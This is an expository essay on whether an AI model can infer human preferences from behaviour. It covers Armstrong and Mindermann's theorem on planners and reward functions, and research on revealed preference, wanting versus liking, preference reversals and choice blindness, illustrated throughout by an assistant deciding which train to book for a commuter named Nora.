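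P(*π* | *R*) = the sum, over all planners, of P(*π* | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

This quantity cannot be calculated until somebody supplies P(*p*), the probability of each planner. If the assistant thinks the sensible planner is three times as likely as each of the others, then seeing Nora keep the booking raises the probability that she likes early trains from a half to two thirds. The increase comes entirely from that extra weight. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap between behaviour and the reward function to the one David Hume saw between "is" and "ought". The comparison is loose, since on some views what Nora wants is just another fact about her, but in both cases the conclusion needs a premise that the evidence does not contain.

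Beliefs add to the ambiguity. In the card game described in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice must match Bob's bet or fold. If she wants money and thinks she has the better hand, she matches it. She also matches it if she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and thinks he has the better hand. Matching the bet rules out some combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't rule out any single belief or desire. In practice, her friends could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that people who judge others this way are already making many normative assumptions.

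### Three readings that fit everything Nora does

Three of the compatible pairs are especially important because anyone who has the policy can construct them without understanding the person at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate.

If we read Nora as fully rational, she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward function gives 1 to what she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this reading, she wanted to grumble at the notice and leave the booking alone, and she also wanted to leave her umbrella on the platform the day she did.

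On the fully anti-rational reading, she always takes the action with the lowest reward, so everything she does goes against her preferences. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternatives.

On the indifferent reading, her reward function is zero everywhere and her planner does not use it. She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine that includes grumbling at notices and catching trains.

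| Reading | Reward for keeping the train and grumbling | Reward for keeping it quietly | Reward for changing back | What an assistant maximising this reward would do in her place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | Exactly what she does |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | Anything except what she does |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

All three descriptions predict the grumble, the train and everything else Nora will ever do. No reasonable observer would accept any of them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them using only her behaviour.

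Several plausible interpretations can also fit the same behaviour equally well. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes a machine that repeatedly presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. A second press of the switch returns it to the first button. The machine may like the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may instead like the second button, in which case the switch frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change what it likes. Armstrong gives the machine's complete algorithm, which is only a few lines long, but nothing in it supports one of these accounts over the others.

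The assistant could face the same question about its own influence. If Nora starts booking early trains herself after the assistant has spent a year moving her onto them, it may have worn down her resistance, cured her of a bad habit or given her a new taste.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate readings

The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, gives no reason beyond taste to reject far-fetched accounts of Nora. One might expect it to, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and scientists get on well enough by choosing a simple one.

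Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million digits from rolls of a die almost certainly have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. The measure depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives any theory they favour the shortest program. They therefore assume a reasonable language, one in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or flipping a sign, take only short programs.

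The argument then runs as follows.

1. Take the simplest pair (*p*, *R*) that is compatible with Nora's policy, whatever it may be, and let its complexity be *m*.
2. Apply *p* to *R*. The result is her policy, and the instruction to do this adds only a little to the program.
3. Wrap the policy in another short instruction: "return this policy whatever the reward function is". Add a reward function of zero. The result is the indifferent reading.

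The indifferent reading therefore has a complexity of at most *m* + *c*, where *c* is the length of the added instructions. Slightly different instructions give the fully rational and fully anti-rational readings. The constant *c* depends on the language, not on how complicated Nora is. If the simplest account of her took a million bits, the degenerate readings might take a few hundred more.

A similar argument applies to the correct reading, supposing there is one. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function. Then (−*p*, −*R*) predicts the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*), because the two minus signs cancel. On the habit reading from the earlier example, the early train was worth 0.4 to Nora and the later one 0.2. Negating that reading gives values of −0.4 and −0.2, and a planner that seeks out what she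 likes least and makes her grumble the same way at every alarm. The negated reading is about as simple as the original and reverses every preference the original assigns her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent reading remains as simple as before, and so do the other two if the planner may read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent reading, which has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the fully rational reading. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Nora follows a fixed routine on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

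Developers use regularisation techniques, which penalise complicated models during training, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, notes that the proof does not clearly extend to these techniques, though he thinks it suggests they would fail too.

### Whether the sensible reading is more complex

The proof shows that the degenerate readings are almost as simple as the simplest one, but not that the sensible reading is more complex than they are. The sensible reading might even be the simplest. If Nora's brain weighs up what she wants and then acts on the result with some laziness and bias, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might go through the same steps. The degenerate readings would then be slightly longer, because they would be copies of that program with a wrapper added.

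Even a slightly longer description can make a degenerate reading much less likely than the sensible one. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a degenerate reading that copies another and adds a twenty-bit wrapper would be about a million times less likely than the original. Occam's razor can therefore mislead the assistant only if the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft objected that it assumed a gap of a certain size, which the reviewer thought unjustified and chosen to make the proof work, and that it put no upper limit on the constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's response persuaded the reviewer that the sensible reading is complex, and the final paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

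Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible reading has to contain more information than the behaviour does, because it must specify how far each of Nora's actions falls short of what would serve her best. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those buyers has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. The fully rational reading doesn't need this detail because it treats none of the behaviour as biased.

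They also argue that the sensible reading depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. Choosing one reading would therefore require information about the judge as well as about Nora. Finally, thinkers have searched for thousands of years for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour, without finding one.

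The long failure to find a method is weak evidence for the conjecture, since nobody has found a short program for Nora's behaviour either, with or without preferences in it. The disagreement between judges shows that there are several sensible readings, but one of them could still be the simplest. The point about bias is stronger but not decisive, because the mechanism that produces her behaviour might also generate the biases without making the program longer. The conjecture is still probably true, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the shortest description of Nora came in two parts, one containing exactly what she would endorse as her goals and the other exactly what she would call her mistakes.

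The mirror-image result is the more damaging of the two, and it does not depend on any such conjecture. A program that searches for the best action is about as long as one that searches for the worst. One may be a few bits shorter, but nothing in the theory of complexity implies that it will be the one that matches what people believe. Simplicity therefore gives the assistant no dependable reason to think that Nora wants what she pursues rather than its opposite.

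### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that cannot learn Nora's reward function might still hope to find a safe course of action, one that works out tolerably whatever she wants. To show that no such course exists, Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that receive a corrupted version of their reward. Regret, in this context, is the difference between the best total reward anyone could achieve for Nora and the total that the assistant's policy achieves. For any policy *π*,

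the largest regret of *π* under any reward function ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any reward function

With a single choice between two trains, and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant books a train worth −1 to Nora and the other was worth 1. If the assistant always books the early train, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and it cannot guarantee less without knowing something about her.

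The bound is a lower limit on regret in the worst case, and does not imply anything about average regret or how likely the worst case is. It covers unusual reward functions, such as that of someone like Nora who would pay to miss every train she booked, and an assistant that could rule these out in advance might do very well. The bound also does not show that any particular method of learning preferences will produce high regret. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret near-maximal, but the result it states is half the maximum. The reviewer who questioned the constant also pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and was not persuaded when the authors replied that the earlier work was unrelated to inferring rewards. The final version credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound, and the paper's real contribution is its result about simplicity.

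### The older ambiguity, in which the planner is known

Researchers had known about a milder problem since 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalised inverse reinforcement learning. Even if the assistant knows that Nora always chooses the best option, several reward functions can explain her choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how she ranks the trains.

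More data can resolve other kinds of ambiguity. Nora's choice between the seven and the nine doesn't show where she would rank the eight, but the assistant can offer her the eight to find out. In principle, by observing her best choices across enough different environments, it could work out everything about her reward function except its scale and starting point. This fails when the planner is unknown, because Nora's behaviour in a new environment is just another part of her policy, which the indifferent reading already accounts for.

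Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the three planners that researchers most often assume, which are perfect optimality, a form of the Boltzmann model, and causal entropy maximisation. The last describes a person who seeks reward but also favours ways of acting that leave room for randomness. They illustrate this planner with a choice between a direct train and a slightly quicker route with several changes. Someone who knows that she makes mistakes may take the direct train, because missing a connection would lose her more time than the quicker route saves.

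They find that, under all three planners, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. They cannot guarantee this in a new environment. An assistant that had learned from Nora's weekday commute could keep booking that commute even if it had picked the wrong one of several reward functions that fit. The error might show up only when she changed jobs or the railway changed its timetable. Combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 for people who maximise causal entropy.

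In practice, developers assume a planner that is somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the problem as finding how much of that error they have to remove. Skalse and Abate give conditions that determine which errors each standard planner tolerates. Each tolerates some, but even a mild error about how a person discounts the future, or about how her actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

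Discounting is likely to cause trouble for Nora's assistant. She loses the sleep tomorrow morning, but the benefits of the meeting may arrive weeks later. Most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Much evidence suggests, however, that people discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. If Nora does this, a standard method would infer a settled dislike of early trains from her horror of the alarm the night before, even though she would gladly have chosen an early train a week earlier.

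These results are mathematical, but Chan and colleagues (2021) found experimentally that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors and that a more accurate planner reduces them. The second finding is more encouraging than anything in Armstrong and Mindermann. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, but developers who have a roughly correct model can at least improve it.

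### Evolved brains and obvious constraints

The theorem covers every possible planner, including many that no living creature could have. Another reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann made strong claims about human beings without involving any, and that existing methods perform well even though they are not guaranteed to recover the true reward function. A theorem does not need experiments, but their absence does count against the conjecture, which is about real people. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that current methods do well on many well-specified problems. A system can imitate Nora with the wrong reward function, but it cannot be relied on to serve her better than she serves herself unless it has the right one.

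Evolution may offer a more promising way to narrow down Nora's possible preferences. An animal that reliably chose the worst available option would have starved, so Nora's brain presumably gets her what she wants more often than not. A commenter applies this idea to Armstrong's machine with the switch, arguing that if pressing the switch lowers a person's evolutionary fitness, then it has damaged her, and her earlier behaviour shows what she wants.

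Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this proposal, in which apparently irrational behaviour counts as rational in the environment where human beings evolved. They reply that it seems extremely difficult to carry out and that it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The reply is convincing, since a woman who decides to have no children is not malfunctioning. Evolution explains why Nora has the mechanisms she has, and anyone may use that fact. But treating the purposes for which those mechanisms evolved as her own is a further normative assumption, of exactly the sort that the theorem requires.

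Looking inside the brain raises the same issue. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice runs when she plays poker. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and matches the bet if it is below a half. A reader would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. That conclusion depends on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest, and neurons have no such names. Evidence from inside the brain can therefore distinguish between preferences that fit the same behaviour, but only if there is a justified way of interpreting it.

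A more modest proposal is to add a few constraints that no one would dispute. In the discussion under Armstrong's essay, a commenter describes going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it. On the fully anti-rational reading, the commenter would rather have been stabbed, and on the indifferent reading, the commenter had no preference either way. The commenter argues that we can surely rule out both readings. Armstrong agrees, but replies that the space of reward functions is vast, and that a great many of those left over are simpler than the right one. He argues that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written the right reward function by hand.

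The commenter answers that a single such test excludes large regions of the space, and that a system could generalise from a reasonable number of tests. The two agree that a few obvious constraints exclude a great deal, but disagree about whether they leave only safe reward functions. Neither offers figures. But the commenter rejects the indifferent reading by assuming that people mind being stabbed, which is an assumption about what people want, so the sandwich example does not count against the theorem itself.

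### Kasparov's victory

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the IBM computer Deep Blue. The theorem implies that his moves are compatible with trying to lose and failing. Stuart Russell objected that believing this would be ridiculous, and questioned whether the theorem had much practical importance. Armstrong reports the objection in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* and agrees with Russell about Kasparov.

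Armstrong then describes games against his own young daughter. He sometimes tried to lose, to encourage her, without making it too obvious, and sometimes he failed because she could not see the trick he had left open for her. So a person can try to lose and still win. Kasparov was playing in public for a prize of $700,000. If he had been playing at home against a small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, Armstrong would expect him to hold back. Both kinds of dollar are coloured paper, and Armstrong denies that the greater value of one is an objective fact about the universe. An observer has to know what they mean to people and cannot learn that from the chess moves alone.

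Russell could answer that the observer can find out by watching what people do for real dollars. People work long hours for dollars and lock them up at night. But to conclude from this that people want dollars, the observer must assume that people mostly work for what they want, and by the theorem that assumption cannot come from behaviour. Every sane person makes this assumption. If developers can easily supply it to a machine, Russell is right that the theorem matters little in practice. Armstrong thinks that language models may already have learned it from human writing.

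The Kasparov case, however, is easier than Nora's. One of the two readings of his victory is absurd, and the very weak assumption that people usually pursue what they want is enough to rule it out. The same assumption would rule out a Nora who has spent her life trying to miss trains. It would do much less to decide between a Nora who dislikes the early train but can't face changing the booking and a Nora who likes it but complains about every alarm. Both kinds of people are common, and both pursue what they want with ordinary human inefficiency.

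### Identical predictions and different trains

The assistant has to care which reading of Nora is true, even if they all predict the same behaviour, because it uses its theory of her to decide what to bring about. Ties of this kind are harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require.

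A comment on the same essay describes a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, she would like to drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, so a system that serves her preferences should help her cut down. On another, she would act like someone who wants heroin if she tried it, so not trying it is the mistake the system should correct instead. Both accounts predict that she will keep drinking coffee and not try heroin as long as the system leaves her alone.

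Another comment points out that the angels could matter after all to someone who cared about their welfare. That person might act differently under the two theories even though she expected to observe exactly the same things. Whether the difference between the theories matters therefore depends on how someone uses them, not on whether they are about physics or psychology.

An assistant that puts Nora on the wrong train will not discover its mistake afterwards if each reading of her preferences comes with a planner that reproduces her whole policy. Every reading then predicts the same response to the nine o'clock train, including whether she will grumble about that one too.

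## Whether a preference exists in the mind before it is expressed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what an observer can learn about Nora. It leaves open whether she preferred one of the trains before she spoke.

Perhaps, in the second or two between reading the notice and saying "great, up at six again", she already favoured one of the trains, and that preference helped to cause both the remark and her leaving the booking alone. The grumble then has a true explanation, even if nobody ever finds it. Or perhaps she had an alarm to dread, a meeting to think about and a habit of complaining, but no ranking of the two trains, so her grumble neither reported a preference nor hid one. She would have ranked them if somebody had asked, and might have ranked them differently if they had asked in a different way.

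### Choice as all there is to preference

Economics offers a rival to the view that preferences are mental states, one that makes no reference to the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid the theory of consumer behaviour of utility, which economists of the time widely thought nobody could measure. He replaced it with conditions on observable choices. For example, if a shopper picks one basket when she could have afforded another, she should not pick the second when she can still afford the first. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Houthakker found conditions on choice in 1950 that had the same implications for demand as the older theory, and that Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

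In the strict form of revealed preference theory, "Nora prefers the seven o'clock train" means only that she takes it when she could have taken the nine o'clock. The remark doesn't count, because it isn't a choice between trains. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008, held that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Any readings of Nora that agreed about all her choices would then be the same reading in different words. That would be enough for an economist who wants to forecast ticket sales, but Nora's assistant could no longer ask its original question, whether it had done her a favour.

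Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that economists often treat as one. The first, about evidence, is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second, about what exists, is that preferences are nothing more than those choices. An economist can accept the first and reject the second, just as an archaeologist whose only evidence is broken pots is still studying the people who used them. Amartya Sen made the related point in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that talk of "revealed" preference makes sense only if there is something to reveal, and that since people can talk, nobody has to rely on their choices alone to find out what they prefer.

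Dietrich and List then compare economics with physics. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories could not be true without them. The best theories of economic decision-making likewise contain relations and functions that play the role of preferences, which move a person to act, and beliefs, which represent the world. Dietrich and List argue that if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally treat these preferences and beliefs as real mental states unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

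Someone who thinks that a good theory need only get the observable facts right will reject the comparison. Even if the comparison is sound, it gives a reason to believe that people have preferences but does not show that Nora has one about these two trains. Standard theory does assume that a person has ranked every pair of options, but that assumption is one of the easiest parts of the theory to doubt.

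The argument is stronger against the idea that rival explanations of the same choices are equally true. Dietrich and List take an example from Sen, in which a dinner guest who likes big apples chooses the medium one from a bowl of three. If the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the hosts' approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company. These explanations can imply the same choices, but they involve different thoughts and experiences. An honest guest would describe those differently depending on which explanation was true. So more than one explanation can fit the evidence while only one is correct.

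The same could be true of the Nora who grumbles by habit and the Nora who dislikes the train but never undoes an arrangement. Dietrich and List need something in her to differ between the two cases, and for that pair it surely would.

### Wasabi, coffee and tea

Philosophers usually bring two further objections against the strict view, and Beck endorses both. The first is that choices can rest on false beliefs. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If preferring is choosing, then Sam prefers wasabi, and anyone who plans Sam's next meal on that basis will serve the wrong food. The second is that the strict view prevents preferences from causing choices. If Nora's preference for the seven o'clock train is just her taking it, then "she took it because she preferred it" means that she took it because she took it.

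Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the first objection. Economists must describe a person's options in a way that fits her beliefs, so they should record that Sam chose what looked like avocado. But the preference can still be a pattern of choice among options described this way. Beck answers that economists would also have to know which believed features matter to the person, which amounts to knowing her motives. This seems too quick, because an observer could discover that Nora chooses differently when she expects a seat, even if the observer has no theory of why. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to both the circularity and the missing causes by rejecting the idea of explanation that these objections assume. On her alternative, a preference can explain a choice by showing that it fits the same pattern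 as many others.

One of Thoma's arguments for the behavioural view is also an argument that some preferences are missing from the mind. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes a woman who usually drinks coffee but has tea before important meetings to stay calm. To fit her choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to describe the options in great detail, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when she isn't running late, when enough is left for her flatmate, and so on. Her own thoughts are much less detailed. She likes the taste of coffee, and she wants to be calm at meetings. One morning, half asleep and with no meeting ahead, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never compared the detailed options, and may first do so when somebody asks her about her choice later.

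Consistent choices do not show that a person has ranked the things she chose between. Beck replies that a preference need not be a conscious verdict. It could be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings, including the parts that are inactive at the moment. This is a functionalist answer, which identifies a mental state by what it does rather than by what it is made of or how it feels. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses of the kind Dietrich and List favour reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, functionalists and sophisticated behaviourists may disagree about little more than how to use the word "mental".

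All of them can agree that Nora had some coarse attitudes before the notice arrived, such as disliking six o'clock alarms and liking to be on time. They could still dispute whether she also had an overall preference between the two trains. Daniel Hausman gave the most exact mentalist definition of preference in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) restates his view that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that a preference compares options and takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Nora's dislike of the alarm is only one consideration. If she has never weighed it against the early arrival, she may have no preference between the trains in Hausman's sense, even though her feelings about alarms are real.

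### Wanting without liking

The neuroscience of reward offers better evidence that something exists before a preference is expressed, although it finds more than one thing there. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull that draws an animal towards it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they describe rats in which they had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats would not seek food and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same tongue movements that healthy rats and human babies make when they taste something sweet. They apparently still liked food even though they had stopped wanting it.

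Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found the reverse in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but the rats showed no more signs of enjoying sweet tastes and, if anything, more signs of disgust. Robinson and Berridge extend the idea to people in their theory of addiction. Repeated drug use sensitises the system for wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

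If wanting and pleasure can occur separately, Nora can want the early train without enjoying any part of it. Her grumble would show her lack of pleasure, and keeping the booking would show that she wants the train. Both signals would be accurate, so an assistant would be mistaken to treat them as a contradiction and try to find the false one.

Her case still differs from that of the rats. Berridge and Robinson's "wanting" is a pull that a sight or a smell can trigger, and an addict may feel it towards a drug while sincerely judging that the drug will do no good. Nora more likely wants the early train because she has thought about her meeting. That leaves at least three states to distinguish: the pleasure of the trip, the pull towards it, and her judgement that it is worthwhile. The experiments, mostly on rats, show that pleasure and pull depend on partly different brain systems. The researchers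 had to infer the rats' pleasure from facial movements, and whether human faces show feeling as dependably is disputed. The experiments do not show which of the three states is the preference that an assistant should serve. Choosing the judgement because Nora would stand by it requires a normative assumption.

### Two questions about one bet

The opposing view draws on experiments in which people's preferences changed with the way researchers asked about them. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

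| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather have the safe bet should ask at least as much for it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern.

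Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people attend to different things when answering the two questions. A person naming a price starts from the prize, which is also in dollars, and does not reduce it enough for the risk of losing. When choosing, she gives more weight to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the same reversals among gamblers playing for money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who hoped to discredit the finding, still found reversals when they used real payments and controlled for other explanations.

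These results refute the idea that people answer both questions by accurately reporting one stored ranking, but they do not show that the students had no ranking. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the possible causes and found that most reversals came from people overpricing the long shot. Only about a tenth came from circular preferences. A student might therefore have had a stable preference for the safe bet but set prices poorly. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also matched the bets so closely that neither was clearly better. If the safe bet had offered a 99% chance of $16, hardly anyone would have needed to construct a preference for it over the long shot.

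Experience can also make reversals disappear. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that people who reversed stopped within a few rounds when the experimenters used their inconsistency to take money from them. Their later consistency fits both the mentalist view, that they learned to express a preference they already had, and the constructivist view, that the losses taught them to form one and keep to it.

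Nora's two signals may differ because her assistant drew them out in different ways. When she is asked whether to change the booking, she has to choose between trains, which brings the meeting to mind. The bedtime notice on her phone doesn't require a choice, and the alarm stands out to her. If so, the difference doesn't mean that she concealed her preference or was mistaken about it.

### The face she did not choose

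One might still expect a student with stable preferences to know why she chose as she did. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then gave participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

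People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Most people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. These explanations differed little from those for real choices on several measures, including certainty and detail.

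Hall, Johansson and colleagues found the same effect in a supermarket in 2010, with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and missed about half of them even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2014 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces twice. In the second round, participants chose a face they had rejected more often if the experimenters had led them to believe they had chosen it the first time.

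Choice blindness, as the researchers call it, is strong evidence that people can invent reasons and take them for memories. This weakens Dietrich and List's suggestion that honest reports would distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. Nora might sincerely tell her assistant that she grumbled because of the alarm, without knowing whether that was true. Choice blindness is much weaker evidence that people had no preference when they first chose. They did pick one face over the other, and the experiment did not examine why. They may have had a slight preference and quickly forgotten it. Few of them can have cared much about the photographs, and people would notice if a picture of someone they cared about, such as a spouse, were swapped for one of a stranger.

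Choosing can, however, change a weak preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many studies in which people rated an option higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that many of these studies would have found this pattern even if no preferences had changed, because the first ratings were noisy and the choice gave more information about what people already preferred. Later experiments that accounted for this still found a change, though usually a smaller one. Kanwal and Tran add that the change occurs most often when the first preference was weak or uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people construct all their preferences as they choose, because it implies that some preferences were already stronger than others before the choice.

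### A mind without depths

Nick Chater, who worked on the 2014 experiment, defends the more radical claim in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that there are no hidden beliefs and motives beneath the stream of conscious thought, and that the brain improvises beliefs and motives from moment to moment. One of his examples is Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. If the text doesn't settle whether she really wanted to die, nothing does, because she exists only in the text. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived would also have no inner record to settle the question. In trying to explain herself, she would be interpreting her own behaviour, much as a reader does.

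Chater expects people's behavior to show patterns, because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones. A person develops habits of thought much as a court builds up precedent. Nora could therefore take early trains for ten years, and defend them in the same words each time, without ever having a stored preference for them. A defender of mental states can't refute Chater by pointing to her consistency.

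But such consistency narrows the difference between the two views. Suppose Nora's memories lead her to favour the seven however anyone asks, whatever her mood and whichever train is the default. A functionalist would call that a preference, since it does everything a preference does, and could call it one even when she isn't thinking about trains. Chater might dislike the word, but an assistant could rely on the disposition in either case. His argument matters most when her improvised answer depends on how the question came up, because then there is no single disposition to describe.

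Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden defend a narrower claim in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise economists who accept that people choose inconsistently but try to recover the preferences people would have shown without their errors. They argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological evidence supports this picture.

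A cafeteria customer might pick cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is not. Even with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, he might still want cake more when it is in front of him. In that case he would be making no error of logic or fact. An economist who supposed that he truly prefers one of them, and that the display leads him into a mistake, could not arrive at a preference independent of the display by correcting his errors.

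The division of Nora into a reward function and a planner has exactly the form that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to. The reward function is the inner agent's wishes, and the planner, with its laziness and bias, is the shell. If Nora would have kept whichever train was already booked, an assistant using this formalism would tend to treat the default as a distortion and look for the preference underneath. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would answer that there may be none. Their answer does not apply to everything she wants. She would undo any booking that made her miss her sister's wedding, whichever train was the default and however the notice was worded. The first position predicts preferences like this, which stay the same however the question is asked, and people clearly have many of them, but Nora may have no such preference between the trains at seven and nine.

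### Learning what one wants, or coming to want it

People often talk as if they had discovered their own preferences, as when someone says she thought she wanted a thing but found it dull once she got it. John Wentworth and David Lorell infer from such remarks that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to evidence. They take this evidence to be the brain's reward signal, roughly the pleasure or disgust that a thing produces.

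In their example, a diner enjoys escamoles and so thinks well of them. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and thinks less of them. Later the diner reflects that anyone would be disgusted by putting insects in their mouth, so the disgust is probably weak evidence of what the diner values, and thinks better of escamoles again. Statisticians call this explaining away, where learning that one cause of an effect was present makes another cause less likely.

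Nora could reason about her own bad mood in this way. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that she dislikes these trips and, independently, a 50% chance that she has slept too little, and that either would put her in a bad mood. The probability of a bad mood is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she finds herself in one, her estimate that she dislikes the trips should rise to 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. When she remembers that she slept only four hours, the estimate falls back to 30%. On this view, her grumble is evidence to Nora as well as to her assistant, and she may misread it too.

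Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that none of this proves that people have values to learn about. A reasoning system could be built to believe that it lives inside a computer game, and it could keep gathering evidence about the positions of objects in the game even though its only input came from a webcam. Steven Byrnes agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he doubts that they converge on anything. Another critic objects that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about her values. This critic compares a teenager's maturing outlook to wine aging in a barrel, which changes without turning into what it always was.

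It can also be unclear which feelings count as evidence of a preference. For example, someone who loves to sing falls ill and finds singing pointless. She could conclude that the illness is interfering with her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well, and no further feeling would settle which is true. Wentworth compares this to uncertainty about temperature in a simple statistical model of a gas. Even complete knowledge of how every particle is moving leaves the temperature slightly uncertain, yet temperature remains a useful and meaningful quantity.

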